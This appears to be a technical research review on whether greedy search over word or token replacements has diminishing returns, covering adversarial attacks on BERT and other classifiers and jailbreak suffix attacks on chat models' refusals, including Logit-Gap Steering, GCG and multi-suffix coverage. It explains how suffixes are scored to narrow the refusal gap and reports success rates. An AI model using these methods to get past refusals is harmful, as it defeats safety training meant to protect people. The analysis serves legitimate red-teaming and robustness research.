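Greedy search can miss an exact solution here. Suppose three words are worth 6, 5 and 5, and the target total is 6. Greedy search first replaces the 6, because that leaves a total of 10, while replacing a 5 would leave 11. It then replaces one of the 5s and stops at a total of 5. Replacing both 5s would have left exactly 6.

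The embeddings in this example are additive. The search is hard because the score peaks at one total instead of rising with the total. A proof that greedy search works must therefore restrict both how words contribute to the classifier's internal sums and how the classifier turns those sums into a score.

### Diminishing returns from max pooling

A convolutional text classifier contains a set of filters, each of which responds to some pattern of words. A filter passes over the text and produces one response for each short window of words. Max pooling then keeps only the strongest response of each filter, and the classifier adds up these maxima with fixed weights. With windows of one word, the simplified network of Lei and colleagues is

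$$C = \sum_j a_j \max_i \phi(w_j \cdot v_i + b_j) + b',$$

where $v_i$ is the embedding of word $i$, $w_j$ and $b_j$ define filter $j$, $a_j$ is its output weight, and $\phi$ is a function that never decreases. They leave out the softmax, and also dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

Max pooling produces diminishing returns because a new response matters only if it exceeds the current maximum. Suppose a filter's strongest response is 2, and replacing word A would create a response of 5 and replacing word B a response of 6. Replacing B first gains 4, but replacing it after A gains only 1. In general, a new response $r$ gains $\max(r - m, 0)$ over a current maximum $m$, which shrinks as $m$ rises.

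The theorem has three conditions:

- The windows do not overlap.
- No output weight is negative. A sum of submodular functions with non-negative weights is submodular, but a negative weight turns a filter's diminishing returns into increasing returns.
- Every replacement raises every filter's response or leaves it unchanged, so the maxima never fall as the attacker changes more words.

The last condition is very restrictive because it rules out words an attacker would naturally pick. To make a classifier mistake a good film review for a bad one, for example, an attacker would pick words that strengthen the response to criticism and weaken the response to praise.

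Even under these conditions, the theorem is false as stated. The proof compares gains from one fixed rewriting of the text at a time, but $f(S)$ is the best score over all rewritings of the words in $S$. Adding a word to $S$ can change which rewriting is best. Suppose there are three filters with output weight 1, and all their responses start at 0. Word P has two replacements. One raises filters 1 and 2 to 1, and the other raises only filter 3 to 1. Word Q has one replacement, which raises filter 1 to 1, and word R has one, which raises filter 2 to 1.

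| Words the attacker may change | Best score |
|---|---|
| P | 2 |
| P and Q | 2 |
| P and R | 2 |
| P, Q and R | 3 |

Letting the attacker change R adds nothing if the attacker can already change only P, but it adds 1 if the attacker can already change both P and Q. In the second case, Q and R cover filters 1 and 2, so the attacker can switch P to filter 3. Returns therefore increase, even though the example meets every condition of the theorem.

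Diminishing returns can also fail when a filter's window covers several words. Suppose the filter's highest response is 3, and in another window, where its response is 0, replacing either of two words would add 2. Replacing one word leaves the maximum at 3, but replacing both raises it to 4. The proof works if each item is a whole window with only one alternative version. The convolutional network that Lei and colleagues attacked had three-word windows and up to 15 replacements per word, so the theorem does not explain their results.

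### Diminishing returns from a concave activation

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries a summary of what it has read so far. In the second network that Lei and colleagues analyse, this summary is a single number $h$, which each word updates:

$$h_t = \phi(w h_{t-1} + u_t).$$

Here $u_t$ is the contribution of the current word, and the final score is a positive multiple of the last $h$. The theorem requires $w$ to be positive and $\phi$ to be non-decreasing and concave, meaning its slope never increases.

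For example, let $\phi$ be the square root, let $w = 1$, and let $h$ start at 0. The text has two words, each contributing 0 at first. The attacker can raise the first word's contribution to 81 and the second's to 16.

| Words changed | Final score |
|---|---|
| Neither | $\sqrt{0 + 0} = 0$ |
| First only | $\sqrt{9 + 0} = 3$ |
| Second only | $\sqrt{0 + 16} = 4$ |
| Both | $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$ |

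Changing the second word gains 4 on its own but only 2 after the first word has been changed, because the first change has already moved the network onto a flatter part of the curve. This happens however many words the network takes as input.

This proof still holds when each word has several possible replacements. Each word contributes a single number, and a larger number always raises the score, so the best replacement for a word doesn't depend on the other words.

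A network with a single hidden unit reduces a text to one number, which is a very poor summary. The word "not" should reverse the effect of the word after it, but in this network an earlier word can only raise or lower the starting point for later ones. The recurrent classifier in Lei and colleagues' experiments had 512 hidden units. Common activation functions are also not concave everywhere. ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, gets steeper at zero, and the S-shaped tanh and sigmoid functions get steeper up to their midpoint.

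### What changes in a transformer

Neither theorem applies to a transformer. Its summary at each position contains thousands of numbers, and a token can raise some while lowering others. Later weights can be positive or negative, so the same change may help the attack in one part of the network and hinder it in another.

Attention is a more basic difference. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, and the weights depend on how well pairs of tokens match. Token B might affect a head's output only when token A is also present. Neither token would then have any effect alone, as in the combination lock.

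Attention can also produce diminishing returns, because the weights in each average must add up to 1. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, and the attacker replaces some of them with tokens that attract nine times as much weight. One such token gets 50% of the attention, two together get 69%, and three get 79%. The gains are 50, 19 and 10 percentage points.

A transformer may therefore have diminishing returns for some groups of tokens and increasing returns for others. Transformers break the conditions in the two theorems, but those conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so this doesn't settle whether transformers have diminishing returns.

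### A weaker guarantee for smooth classifiers

The guarantee for scores without exact diminishing returns holds whenever the submodularity ratio is above 0, which is called weak submodularity. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) uses this theory to link how easily an attacker can fool a classifier to the classifier's regularity, roughly how smoothly its output varies.

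A simplified calculation shows why smoothness helps. Suppose each word has one possible replacement, and a straight-line approximation at the current text predicts that a group of replacements will raise the score by $G$ in total. If the slope changes only slowly, the prediction cannot be far wrong. Changes to different words also move the input in perpendicular directions, so the error limit for the group is just the sum of the limits for its members. Let that sum be at most $rG$. The separate gains then add up to at least $(1 - r)G$, and the joint gain is at most $(1 + r)G$. If this holds from every starting set, the submodularity ratio is at least

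$$\frac{1 - r}{1 + r}.$$

With $r = 0.1$ the ratio is at least 0.82, and greedy building reaches at least 56% of the best score. With $r = 1$ the guarantee disappears. For a language model, $r$ could easily be large, because swapping one token for another moves the input a long way in embedding space.

Wang and colleagues also based an attack on orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method from signal processing. In its usual form, the method picks the feature with the largest slope, refits everything chosen so far, and recalculates the slopes before the next pick. They proved guarantees for the attack's running time and strength.

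The same theory can help a defender. Suppose greedy search always achieves at least 56% of the largest possible increase in the probability of a wrong label. If it raises that probability by only 0.10 on some input, then no attack of the same size can raise it by more than about 0.18. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how to certify that a classifier with categorical inputs resists every attack up to a given size. Exact certification is NP-hard, but they showed that a greedy exploration of possible attacks can handle it for classifiers that meet a mild smoothness condition. Smoothness that makes a classifier easier to attack therefore also makes it easier to certify.

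### Counterexamples on BERT

BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018, and developers often fine-tune it to classify text. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the local search over word replacements, found a counterexample to diminishing returns in a version that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They were trying to make it label a positive review as negative, and the counterexample involves the replacement words "get" and "cinema".

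| Replacements | Probability of "negative" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00002432 | −10.624 |
| "get" | 0.00002724 | −10.511 |
| "cinema" | 0.00002664 | −10.533 |
| Both | 0.00003141 | −10.368 |

Adding "get" raises the probability by 4.8 millionths when "cinema" is already present, but by only 2.9 millionths on its own, so the score is not submodular.

Measuring the score as a probability explains only a small part of the violation. If the two effects were exactly additive in log-odds, the gain from "get" after "cinema" would be 3.2 millionths. The rest of the increase is an interaction that remains in log-odds, where the gain also rises, from 0.113 to 0.165. A scale that flattened out more sharply could remove this particular violation, but log-odds doesn't.

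The example refutes exact diminishing returns for one review and one classifier, but it is weak evidence about how the score behaves over a whole attack. Together, the two words raise the log-odds by 0.26, which is 25% more than the sum of their separate effects. The attacker needs a rise of 10.6 to reach a probability of one half.

*Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), from the same year and largely the same researchers, presents a BERT example meant to show that adding a replacement can lower the score and that gains can increase. The score is one minus the probability of the correct label. It is 0.0041 for the original text, 0.0322 with the replacement "weirdest", 0.0020 with "probably", and 0.0044 with both.

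These numbers show that a replacement can lower the score, since "probably" cuts it from 0.0041 to 0.0020. But they show diminishing rather than increasing returns, because "weirdest" adds 0.0281 alone and only 0.0024 after "probably". The paper reverses these two gains when it says that they violate submodularity. Changing the scale to log-odds doesn't make the claim true, because the gain still falls, from 2.1 to 0.8. Swapping the scores with and without "probably" would produce increasing returns, but "probably" would then no longer lower the score, so a simple misprint doesn't explain the problem.

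This paper's definition of the score can itself create violations of diminishing returns, because the score jumps to 1 as soon as the classifier picks a wrong label. Suppose three replacements each add 0.2 to the probability of the wrong label in a two-way choice, starting from 0. The score goes from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.4, and then to 1, because a probability of 0.6 is enough to change the label. The third replacement raises the score by 0.6, even though the effects on the probability are additive.

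The 300 submodularity tests by Liu and colleagues provide broader evidence, covering three kinds of network: a convolutional one for news, a recurrent one for short film reviews and BERT for longer ones. The convolutional result shows that the simplified network in Lei and colleagues' theorem is a poor guide to how a trained one behaves. It does not directly contradict the theorem, because the tests treated each replacement word as an item and allowed replacements that lower the score.

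### How much better other searches do

If violations of diminishing returns made greedy search much less effective, a more thorough search should find many attacks that greedy search misses. In 2019, Lei and colleagues compared three methods on small convolutional classifiers, which are now mainly of historical interest. One-word greedy search tests individual replacements and keeps the best. The gradient method chooses replacements using a linear approximation of the classifier. Gradient-guided greedy search uses the gradient to pick the five most influential words, tries combinations of replacements for them, and repeats. Each method could replace up to 20% of the words.

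| Task | One-word greedy | Gradient | Gradient-guided greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 28.4% | 12.8% | 45.4% |
| Spam | 24.9% | 3.4% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 45.0% | 9.1% | 55.9% |

The gradient-guided search succeeded most often and took between a fifth and a third as long as one-word greedy. The experiment can't separate two possible reasons why it did better. Some words may work better together than apart. But Lei and colleagues also left a little dropout on during the attacks, which made the classifier's output vary at random, and this noise could hide the effect of one word more easily than the effect of five.

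The gradient method's poor results show that slopes are a bad guide to the effects of real word replacements. Those effects could still add up, since each one might be fixed even if the slope predicts it badly. Lei and colleagues also compared the methods only with one another and never calculated the best possible attack, so their figures don't show how close any of the searches came to it.

Liu and colleagues' comparison is more useful because it tests plain greedy building against their local search, which can also undo and swap earlier choices. The third method, particle swarm optimisation, improves a whole population of candidate texts at once and takes the most computation. The table gives each search's success rate against BERT and, in brackets, the average number of times it ran the classifier.

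| Task | Plain greedy | Local search | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 91.2% (3,967) | 94.2% (4,332) | 94.8% (5,375) |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 88.7% (266) | 88.9% (343) | 89.4% (1,642) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 75.8% (174) | 76.4% (233) | 76.4% (2,151) |

Local search beat plain greedy by 0.2 to 3.0 percentage points here, and by 0.1 to 0.5 points on recurrent classifiers for the same three tasks. The paper's main results table, however, gives local search 89.6% on the short reviews, which would make the gap on those reviews 0.9 points. Revising earlier choices therefore helped only slightly, even though almost none of the scores the researchers tested were submodular.

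Shortcuts that use less computation lowered the success rate much more. One popular method ranks the words by importance once and then replaces them in that order. On another collection of film reviews, it fooled BERT 78.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% for local search, though local search ran the classifier almost five times as often. That comparison didn't include plain greedy, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the fixed ranking and how much from the inability to undo choices.

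Better search can matter more on harder tasks. In the multi-objective paper, Liu and colleagues tested HydraText, which randomly inserts, deletes and exchanges replacements, with a second objective of changing as few words as possible. Against a BERT news classifier, it succeeded on 75.0% of texts, compared with 66.4% for particle swarm, and ran the classifier about a quarter as often. Both methods drew their replacement words from the same kind of dictionary, so the difference probably comes from the search. The greedy methods tested there used other word lists, which makes their lower success rates harder to interpret.

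Success rates also don't measure how good the attacks are. Every search in the local-search experiments stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake, so two methods could have equal success rates even if one could have reached much higher scores. Similar rates might also mean that most texts were easy to attack, or that no successful attack existed for the remaining ones.

Liu and colleagues tested every permitted combination of replacements for one short film review on BERT, and found that local search came close to the best possible score. They also used these results to calculate their theoretical lower bound for the review, which was very close to 0.5. Because the score is a probability, even a perfectly submodular score would normally give a bound of about 0.5, so any violations of diminishing returns in this review must have been tiny. But one review is not enough to tell how often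 violations are this small.

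## Do token effects on refusal simply add up?

BERT only picks a label. For refusal by a chat model, the most direct evidence on how token effects combine comes from *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025), which introduces an attack that assumes the effects add up. The attack scores each candidate token once, directly after the harmful request, and sums the scores as if no token changed the effect of another. It works on many open-weight models, but the revised paper, accepted at NeurIPS 2026, also reports that for some models the scores are poor predictors of the tokens' combined effect.

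### Measuring the refusal gap

Let $h$ be the model's internal state just before it replies, $R$ a list of words that open refusals and $A$ a list of words that open compliant answers. If $\ell_t(h)$ is the logit of token $t$, the refusal gap is

$$G(h) = \max_{t \in R} \ell_t(h) - \max_{t \in A} \ell_t(h).$$

A gap of 6 means the top refusal token is about 400 times as probable as the top compliance token. Li and Liu compiled the lists of refusal and compliance tokens by hand from the first tokens of models' replies to harmful, harmless and neutral requests.

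They used AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to compare models before and after safety training. In the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the gap between refusal and compliance logits was wider after training for 97.5% to 99.8% of the requests. They suggest informally that training raises refusal logits relative to compliance logits because it rewards refusals, but they present the widening as an observed regularity, not a theorem. These percentages don't show how much the gap widened.

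The first token doesn't always reveal what a model will do, though Li and Liu estimate that it does for 92% to 99% of requests. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026), which also reduces refusal to one token, found that in about 10% of its cases the jailbroken reply began with the same word as the refusal.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the word lists. Li and Liu recalculated it on 100 requests with different lists. The table gives the average gap in logits and, in brackets, the share of requests where it was positive.

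| Word lists | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4 (99%) | 12.7 (100%) | 14.3 (100%) |
| Synonyms added | 4.4 (99%) | 12.7 (100%) | 14.3 (100%) |
| Three words each | 1.8 (85%) | −0.3 (52%) | 0.9 (79%) |
| Adjusted for leading spaces | 0.9 (86%) | 5.2 (96%) | 2.1 (91%) |

Synonyms made no difference because the highest-scoring tokens were already on the lists. But with three words per list, Llama seemed to favour compliance on about half of the harmful requests before any attack. The last row adjusts for spacing, because a word with a leading space is usually a different token from the same word without one. This adjustment also changed which requests had the widest gaps, and on Gemma the rank correlation with the original gaps was only 0.48. Li and Liu therefore advise against comparing gap sizes between models with different tokenizers.

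*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports more stable results for a similar measure. On 60 cases from Llama-3.1-8B, five versions of the word lists separated successful from failed attacks almost equally well. The two findings are compatible because a measure can still rank successes above failures when its size changes. But few of the 60 attacks succeeded, so the paper presents the result only as a sanity check.

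The two maxima in the definition can also create interactions that don't come from the model's internals. Suppose that token effects on every logit add up exactly, that two refusal words both have a logit of 6, and that the top compliance word has a logit of 0. Token A lowers the first refusal word by 3, and token B lowers the second by 3. Either token alone leaves the gap at 6, because the other refusal word still has a logit of 6, but together they cut it to 3, as in the combination lock example. The compliance maximum can have the opposite effect. If one token raises a compliance word to 3 and another raises a different compliance word to 3, either token alone cuts the gap to 3, and using both cuts it no further. A real model can begin a refusal or an answer in many ways, so the gap could show both increasing and diminishing returns even if the logits showed neither.

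### The additive surrogate

Write $r(t \mid h)$ for the amount by which token $t$ narrows the gap when the model is in state $h$. If $h_0$ is the state after the request and $h_i$ the state after $i$ suffix tokens, then

$$G(h_0) - G(h_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} r(t_i \mid h_{i-1}).$$

This is true of every model because the intermediate gaps cancel. Each term depends on all the tokens before it, so this isn't additivity. Li and Liu get an additive formula by replacing every $h_{i-1}$ with $h_0$. They call the result a surrogate because it stands in for the suffix's real effect.

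Their score for a token has two further terms:

$$\tilde F(t) = r(t \mid h_0) - \lambda_1 K(t) + \lambda_2 A(t).$$

$K(t)$ is a rough estimate of how far the token pushes the model away from its behaviour before safety training. They approximate it by the rise in the top refusal logit relative to the logit of a neutral word. $A(t)$ is the rise in the top compliance logit, which they use as a stand-in for the reward the model would have received in training. In their experiments both weights equal 1, and the definitions then reduce to

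$$\tilde F(t) = 2\,r(t \mid h_0) + n(t),$$

where $n(t)$ is the change in the neutral word's logit. The score is therefore mostly the token's measured effect on the gap, counted twice.

The attack sorts the tokens by score and adds them to the suffix until the running total reaches the initial gap. Suppose the gap is 6 and the scores are as follows.

| Token | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
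| A | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| D | 0.8 | not needed |

Three tokens are enough, but no two are, because the two highest scores add up to only 5.5. In any list of scores, no $k$ of them add up to more than the $k$ largest, so sorting the tokens by score and taking them from the top always finds the shortest solution to the surrogate problem.

However, the model's state changes with every token it reads. Suppose the scores above are the tokens' true effects directly after the request, but A and B act on the same part of the computation, so B closes only 0.5 once A is present. Suppose also that C and D are two halves of a phrase that closes 6 as a whole. The sorted suffix A, B, C then closes 4.5 and fails, while C and D would have succeeded with two tokens. The proof that sorting is optimal applies only when the effects add up, and here they don't. Li and Liu acknowledge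 this limitation. They offer the proof as motivation for the method and warn that the approximation may get worse beyond about ten tokens.

The problem affects greedy building less because it remeasures every candidate after each pick. If the surrogate fails, that is therefore evidence against additivity, but not necessarily against greedy search.

### How well the scores predict joint effects

Li and Liu tested the scores in four ways that bear on additivity, mostly on the smallest model they used from each family.

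| Test | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with a single token's true effect after the request | 0.818 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| Correlation with the token's realised effect inside the suffix | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Advantage of the top-scoring first token over a random candidate, in logits | +5.6 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
| Advantage of score-ranked suffixes over random ones, in percentage points of attack success | +2.0 | +10.0 | −1.3 |

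The high figures in the top row are weak evidence of additivity. They compare a token's score with its true effect in the same place, with no other suffix tokens present, and the score already includes that effect. The candidate pools were also small. On Llama, 89% of the 20 highest-scoring tokens were among the 20 that narrowed the gap most, but picking at random from the pool of about 30 tokens would have given 67%.

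The second row tests whether each token has a fixed effect. If it did, its score at the start would predict its effect later in the suffix. Based on the squared correlations, the scores account for 1% of the variation on Qwen, 18% on Llama and 36% on Gemma. The neutral-word term adds some noise to the scores, but the top row suggests it is too little to explain a drop from 0.82 to 0.11. On Qwen, then, a token's effect seems to depend almost entirely on context.

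These correlations are evidence against additivity, but they are consistent with diminishing returns. If tokens lose different amounts of their effect as the suffix grows, the scores will predict badly even though no token's effect ever increases. A high correlation wouldn't have proved additivity either. If every token lost half of its effect in context, the correlation would be perfect, but the predicted total would be twice the real one.

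For the last row, Li and Liu built suffixes for 50 requests by taking the highest-scoring candidate at each step, and compared them with suffixes built from random candidates in the same filtered pool. An advantage of 2 points is only one request and 10 points is five, so even the Llama result could be chance. The size of the advantage also doesn't follow the values in the third row. Choosing the first token by score helped most on Qwen, by 5.6 logits, but that gain had almost disappeared by the time the suffix was complete.

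Every suffix in this experiment ended with the same short affirmative opener, which is a fairly strong attack on its own. Across 520 requests, the opener alone succeeded on 58.5% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 20.4% for Gemma-2B. The score-ranked suffixes, which put other tokens before the opener, succeeded on 40% and 10% of the 50 requests. The sets of requests differ, so the comparison is rough, but the extra tokens may have weakened the attack on these two models. They seem to have helped on Llama, where the opener alone succeeded on 22.9% and the score-ranked suffixes on 50%.

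### Phrases, sentence ends and word order

Some of the surrogate's failures would also be a problem for the theorems about greedy search. Diminishing returns would fail if the words of a phrase together closed more of the gap than the sum of what they close separately. Li and Liu give this possibility as a reason to search over groups of tokens, because a search that scores single tokens may miss reductions that several tokens produce jointly.

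Their results fit that explanation without proving it. They built one set of suffixes from grammatical phrases and another from fragments that did not have to be fluent, then compared the suffix with the highest total score from each set. The phrase suffix had a higher success rate on 9 of 13 models. On Qwen3-32B it succeeded 67.5% of the time, against 14.4% for the fragment suffix, but on Gemma-7B the fragment suffix did better, at 36.4% against 18.1%. Because the two sets contain different words, the phrases might have succeeded because their individual words were more effective, not because the words strengthened one another's effects. A cleaner test would measure the effect of each word in a phrase alone and then of the whole phrase.

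Sentence endings affect a different property, monotonicity. Li and Liu tracked the gap token by token through one suffix on each of three small models. It narrowed within a sentence but could widen again when the sentence ended. They also measured how much more probable each suffix token was after a harmful request than after a neutral greeting. Across 50 requests, this difference fell at sentence boundaries by an average of 4.9 logits on Llama-3.2-1B and 9.5 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. A separate model trained to score text for safety also gave worse scores at the boundaries, while a general-purpose reward model showed no such pattern ($p = 0.6$). This suggests that the effect comes from safety training and not just from sentence structure.

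If a full stop always widened the gap by 2 logits, monotonicity would fail but additivity would still hold, because a token's fixed contribution can be negative. Additivity fails if the full stop changes the effect of the words after it. The measurements suggest that it does, because the drop also affects the next token.

Word order matters too. Apart from line breaks, two of the Gemma suffixes contain the same fragments in different orders. On Gemma-7B, the first succeeded on 25.2% of 520 requests and the second on 36.4%. On Gemma-2B the first did better, with 25.8% against 21.4%. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which tokens optimised to precede a request worked only when moved to the end, and tokens optimised for the end worked in neither place.

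A score that depends only on which tokens the suffix contains cannot reproduce these differences, so the surrogate misses the effect of order. The broader kind of additivity, in which token $t$ has a fixed value $w_i(t)$ in position $i$, could still hold if, for example, a fragment were always worth more near the end. The correlations in the previous table don't rule this out either, because they compare a token's effect inside the suffix with its effect at the start, where both its position and the surrounding tokens are different.

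### Why eight suffixes break more requests than one

The highest success rates in *Logit-Gap Steering* come from trying eight suffixes on each request and counting the attack as successful if any of them works. Li and Liu compared their eight suffixes with eight strings of random characters and eight GCG suffixes, all followed by an affirmative opener, and averaged the results over 13 models.

| Suffixes | One attempt | Eight attempts |
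|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 31.7% | 54.4% |
| GCG | 31.0% | 64.7% |
| Li and Liu | 31.0% | 76.9% |

On a single attempt, Li and Liu's carefully scored suffixes did no better than random characters. They did better over eight attempts because different suffixes failed on different requests. The average correlation between the results of two suffixes was 0.22 for Li and Liu's set, 0.40 for GCG and 0.54 for random characters. The low correlation in Li and Liu's set is partly due to the design of the comparison, since their suffixes came from two search methods with four selection rules, while the GCG suffixes differed only in their random seeds.

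The gain from extra attempts has diminishing returns, but for a reason that is independent of how the model represents refusal. Let $B(s)$ be the set of requests that suffix $s$ breaks. The number of requests that a collection $S$ of suffixes breaks is

$$F(S) = \Big| \bigcup_{s \in S} B(s) \Big|.$$

This is a coverage function, like the sensors and rooms in the earlier example. A new suffix $u$ adds the requests in $B(u)$ that no suffix in $S$ has already broken. Adding other suffixes to $S$ can only shrink this set, so the marginal gain of $u$ never grows. $F$ is therefore monotone and exactly submodular. *PC-SubMax* (2026) gives the same proof for a coverage score that it uses to shorten prompts.

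The proof holds for any sets $B(s)$. Even if the tokens in every suffix had no effect until the last one was in place, the number of requests broken would still have diminishing returns as suffixes were added. The items being added are whole suffixes, which the attacker sends in separate messages, so tokens from different suffixes never appear together.

On Qwen2.5-72B, Li and Liu's eight suffixes individually broke between 2.3% and 15.4% of the requests. These rates add up to 64.6%, but at least one suffix broke 37.9% of the requests. If the successes had been statistically independent, that figure would have been 49.5%, so the suffixes tended to break the same requests and left many unbroken.

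If an attacker greedily selects eight suffixes from a large library, the classical theorem guarantees at least 63% of the best coverage any eight could achieve on the requests used for selection. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) applies the theorem to choosing a few internal components that steer a model in the desired direction on as many prompts as possible. Picking the suffixes with the highest individual success rates has no such guarantee, because they may all break the same requests. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) found a similar problem for defenders choosing attacks to improve a model's safety. The attacks that contributed most individually did not necessarily form the best set.

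If a model's replies vary at random, the expected number of broken requests is an average of coverage functions, which is also submodular. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*. They had GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, write random continuations of harmful requests, and sent the results to six target models. The attack used no gradients or token scores. On average it succeeded on 32.7% of requests with one attempt, 60.0% with ten and 79.5% with a hundred. After the first attempt, the next nine added about 3 points each, and the following ninety about 0.2 points each.

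If every request had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, ten attempts would have broken 98% of the requests. The slower rise means requests or target models differ greatly in vulnerability. Beetham and colleagues also prove that the best of $N$ random suffixes falls short of an ideal attacker by at most a constant divided by $N - 1$, in expectation. The bound comes from repeated sampling and needs no assumption about how tokens combine.

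### Token interactions measured in other tasks

To find out how tokens combine within one suffix, researchers need to measure interactions directly. *NeuroGame Transformer* (2026) gives the standard formula for two tokens $a$ and $b$ in a context $C$:

$$I(a, b \mid C) = f(C \cup \{a, b\}) - f(C \cup \{a\}) - f(C \cup \{b\}) + f(C).$$

The score $f$ is additive if this quantity is zero for every pair in every context, submodular if it is never positive, and supermodular if it is never negative. The quantity is about +0.051 in log-odds for "get" and "cinema" in the BERT example.

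*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) measured an averaged form of this quantity in GPT-2 and BERT on ordinary sentences. Interactions were strongest between neighbouring tokens and weakened as the tokens got farther from each other or from the predicted token. If the same holds for refusal, token effects are less likely to simply add up in a suffix, because its tokens are adjacent and close to the start of the reply. But the study converted logits to probabilities first, which can itself create interactions.

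Even a few interactions between inputs can matter. *SPEX* (2025) describes a method that searches for the few groups of inputs that interact most strongly. On three tasks with long inputs, explanations that included these groups reproduced language models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than explanations that gave each input one fixed weight. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up, cites earlier evidence that transformers have sparse spectra, in which a small number of interaction terms account for most of the output. A greedy search could do well on such a model as long as the tokens it needs are not among the few whose effects depend on one another.

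Results from adversarial search suggest that whether token effects add up depends on the task. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes a search for short strings that cause errors on many inputs. Beam search gave little or no improvement in attacks on classifiers but helped substantially against systems that answer questions about a passage. Words may need to work together to make such a system produce a chosen answer, but not to change a classifier's label.

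Evidence from finished GCG suffixes is harder to interpret. *Mask-GCG* (2025) tried to remove unnecessary tokens from suffixes without making the attack worse. Averaged over three models, it removed 4.1% of the tokens in 20-token suffixes and 7.5% in 30-token ones, or about one and two tokens respectively. For two variants of GCG, the averages were between 1.5% and 4.5%. Few tokens were redundant, so the returns from adding tokens had not diminished to zero. But we would see this both if token effects simply added up and if removing any one token destroyed the whole effect.

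The closest published measurement used instructions rather than attacks. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, collected short pieces of advice that can improve a model's performance on a task when added to the prompt. They measured the gain from each piece alone, then added the pieces one after another and compared the combined gain with the sum of the separate gains.

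| Benchmark | Sum of separate gains divided by joint gain | Median |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 to 9 | 6.3 |
| IFBench | 2 to 25 | 11.6 |
| AIME | 3 to 61 | 20 |

The joint gain never exceeded the sum of the separate gains at any step. Spangher and colleagues therefore put the submodularity ratio at 1 along the search path, though they note that this comparison checks a necessary condition for submodularity and doesn't prove it. The gains were far from additive. On AIME, pieces whose separate gains added up to 20 points would typically have raised the score by only 1 point together. The real overlap is probably smaller, because the researchers measured each piece once, on 100 items, and used only those with a positive result, so the sum is inflated by gains that were partly luck.

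They also tested whether pieces that had seemed useless alone could help in pairs. On one benchmark, none of 120 random pairs of these pieces helped by more than the noise in the scores. A sample this small could still miss the effect if up to about 2.5% of pairs worked together, and they didn't test triples. Monotonicity did fail, since removing 3% or 4% of the pieces from the final prompts on two benchmarks raised the score.

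The same paper also reports the opposite result. For nine sets of grading criteria, Spangher and colleagues measured how well each subset of the criteria reproduced an overall judgement. The criteria complemented one another, with submodularity ratios between 0.13 and 0.41. At those ratios, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach only 12% to 34% of the best possible score. So even within one study of language models, text can combine with diminishing or increasing returns, depending on what the score measures.

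*KITE* (2025) reports submodularity ratios mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, with a low of 0.395, for choosing worked examples to put in a prompt. But its score comes from the examples' embeddings, so the ratios describe how similar the examples are, not how a model responds to them.

### An exhaustive test on a small pool

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent measurement for refusal, although a small version would be simple to run. A researcher could take a pool of 12 tokens and measure the refusal gap for every ordered choice of 4 of them. That gives $12 \times 11 \times 10 \times 9 = 11{,}880$ suffixes, or 13,345 with all the shorter ones, including the empty suffix. The researcher would then know exactly which suffix in the pool is best, which is not possible when attacking a full vocabulary.

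Building a suffix greedily takes only $12 + 11 + 10 + 9 = 42$ trials on the same pool. The result should be compared with both the true optimum and the best of 42 random suffixes, which would rank about 276th out of 11,880 on average. A greedy suffix in the top 2% would be weak evidence of useful structure, because random sampling does about as well.

The same data would separate the properties that Li and Liu's figures mix together:

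- **Order.** Each set of 4 tokens has 24 orders, and the spread of their scores shows how much order matters.
- **Additivity.** A model with one fixed weight for each token in each position has 48 weights. The share of the variation among the 11,880 scores that it explains measures the broader kind of additivity, which the published correlations leave open.
- **Diminishing returns.** After averaging over orders, the researcher can calculate the interaction of all 66 pairs of tokens in every context of up to two others. That gives 3,696 values, and their signs show where returns diminish and where they increase.
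- **Curvature and the submodularity ratio.** Both follow from the same averages, restricted to sets of at most 4 tokens. Spangher and colleagues warn that a ratio estimated from a sample of sets can only be too high, since the worst set may be missing. Checking every set avoids this.

One token with almost no effect could ruin either of the last two numbers, so the full distribution of interactions, measured in logits, would be more informative. The researcher would also have to report how often adding a token widens the gap. Because the maxima used to compute the gap create interactions of their own, the test should also record the logits of individual refusal and compliance words.

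The choice of pool would strongly affect the answer. Twelve tokens with high individual scores would show whether the tokens that Li and Liu's method selects weaken one another's effects. Twelve tokens from fluent phrases would be more likely to reveal words that work only in combination, and twelve random tokens would provide a baseline. Even a clear result would cover only 12 tokens out of perhaps 100,000, in suffixes much shorter than GCG's, so the test would need many pools and many requests. Running one pool on 100 requests would take about 1.3 million short runs of the model, compared with the equivalent of 3.25 million that Li and Liu estimate for a single GCG search for a suffix that works across many requests.

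## Does token swapping succeed through good structure or because working attacks are common?

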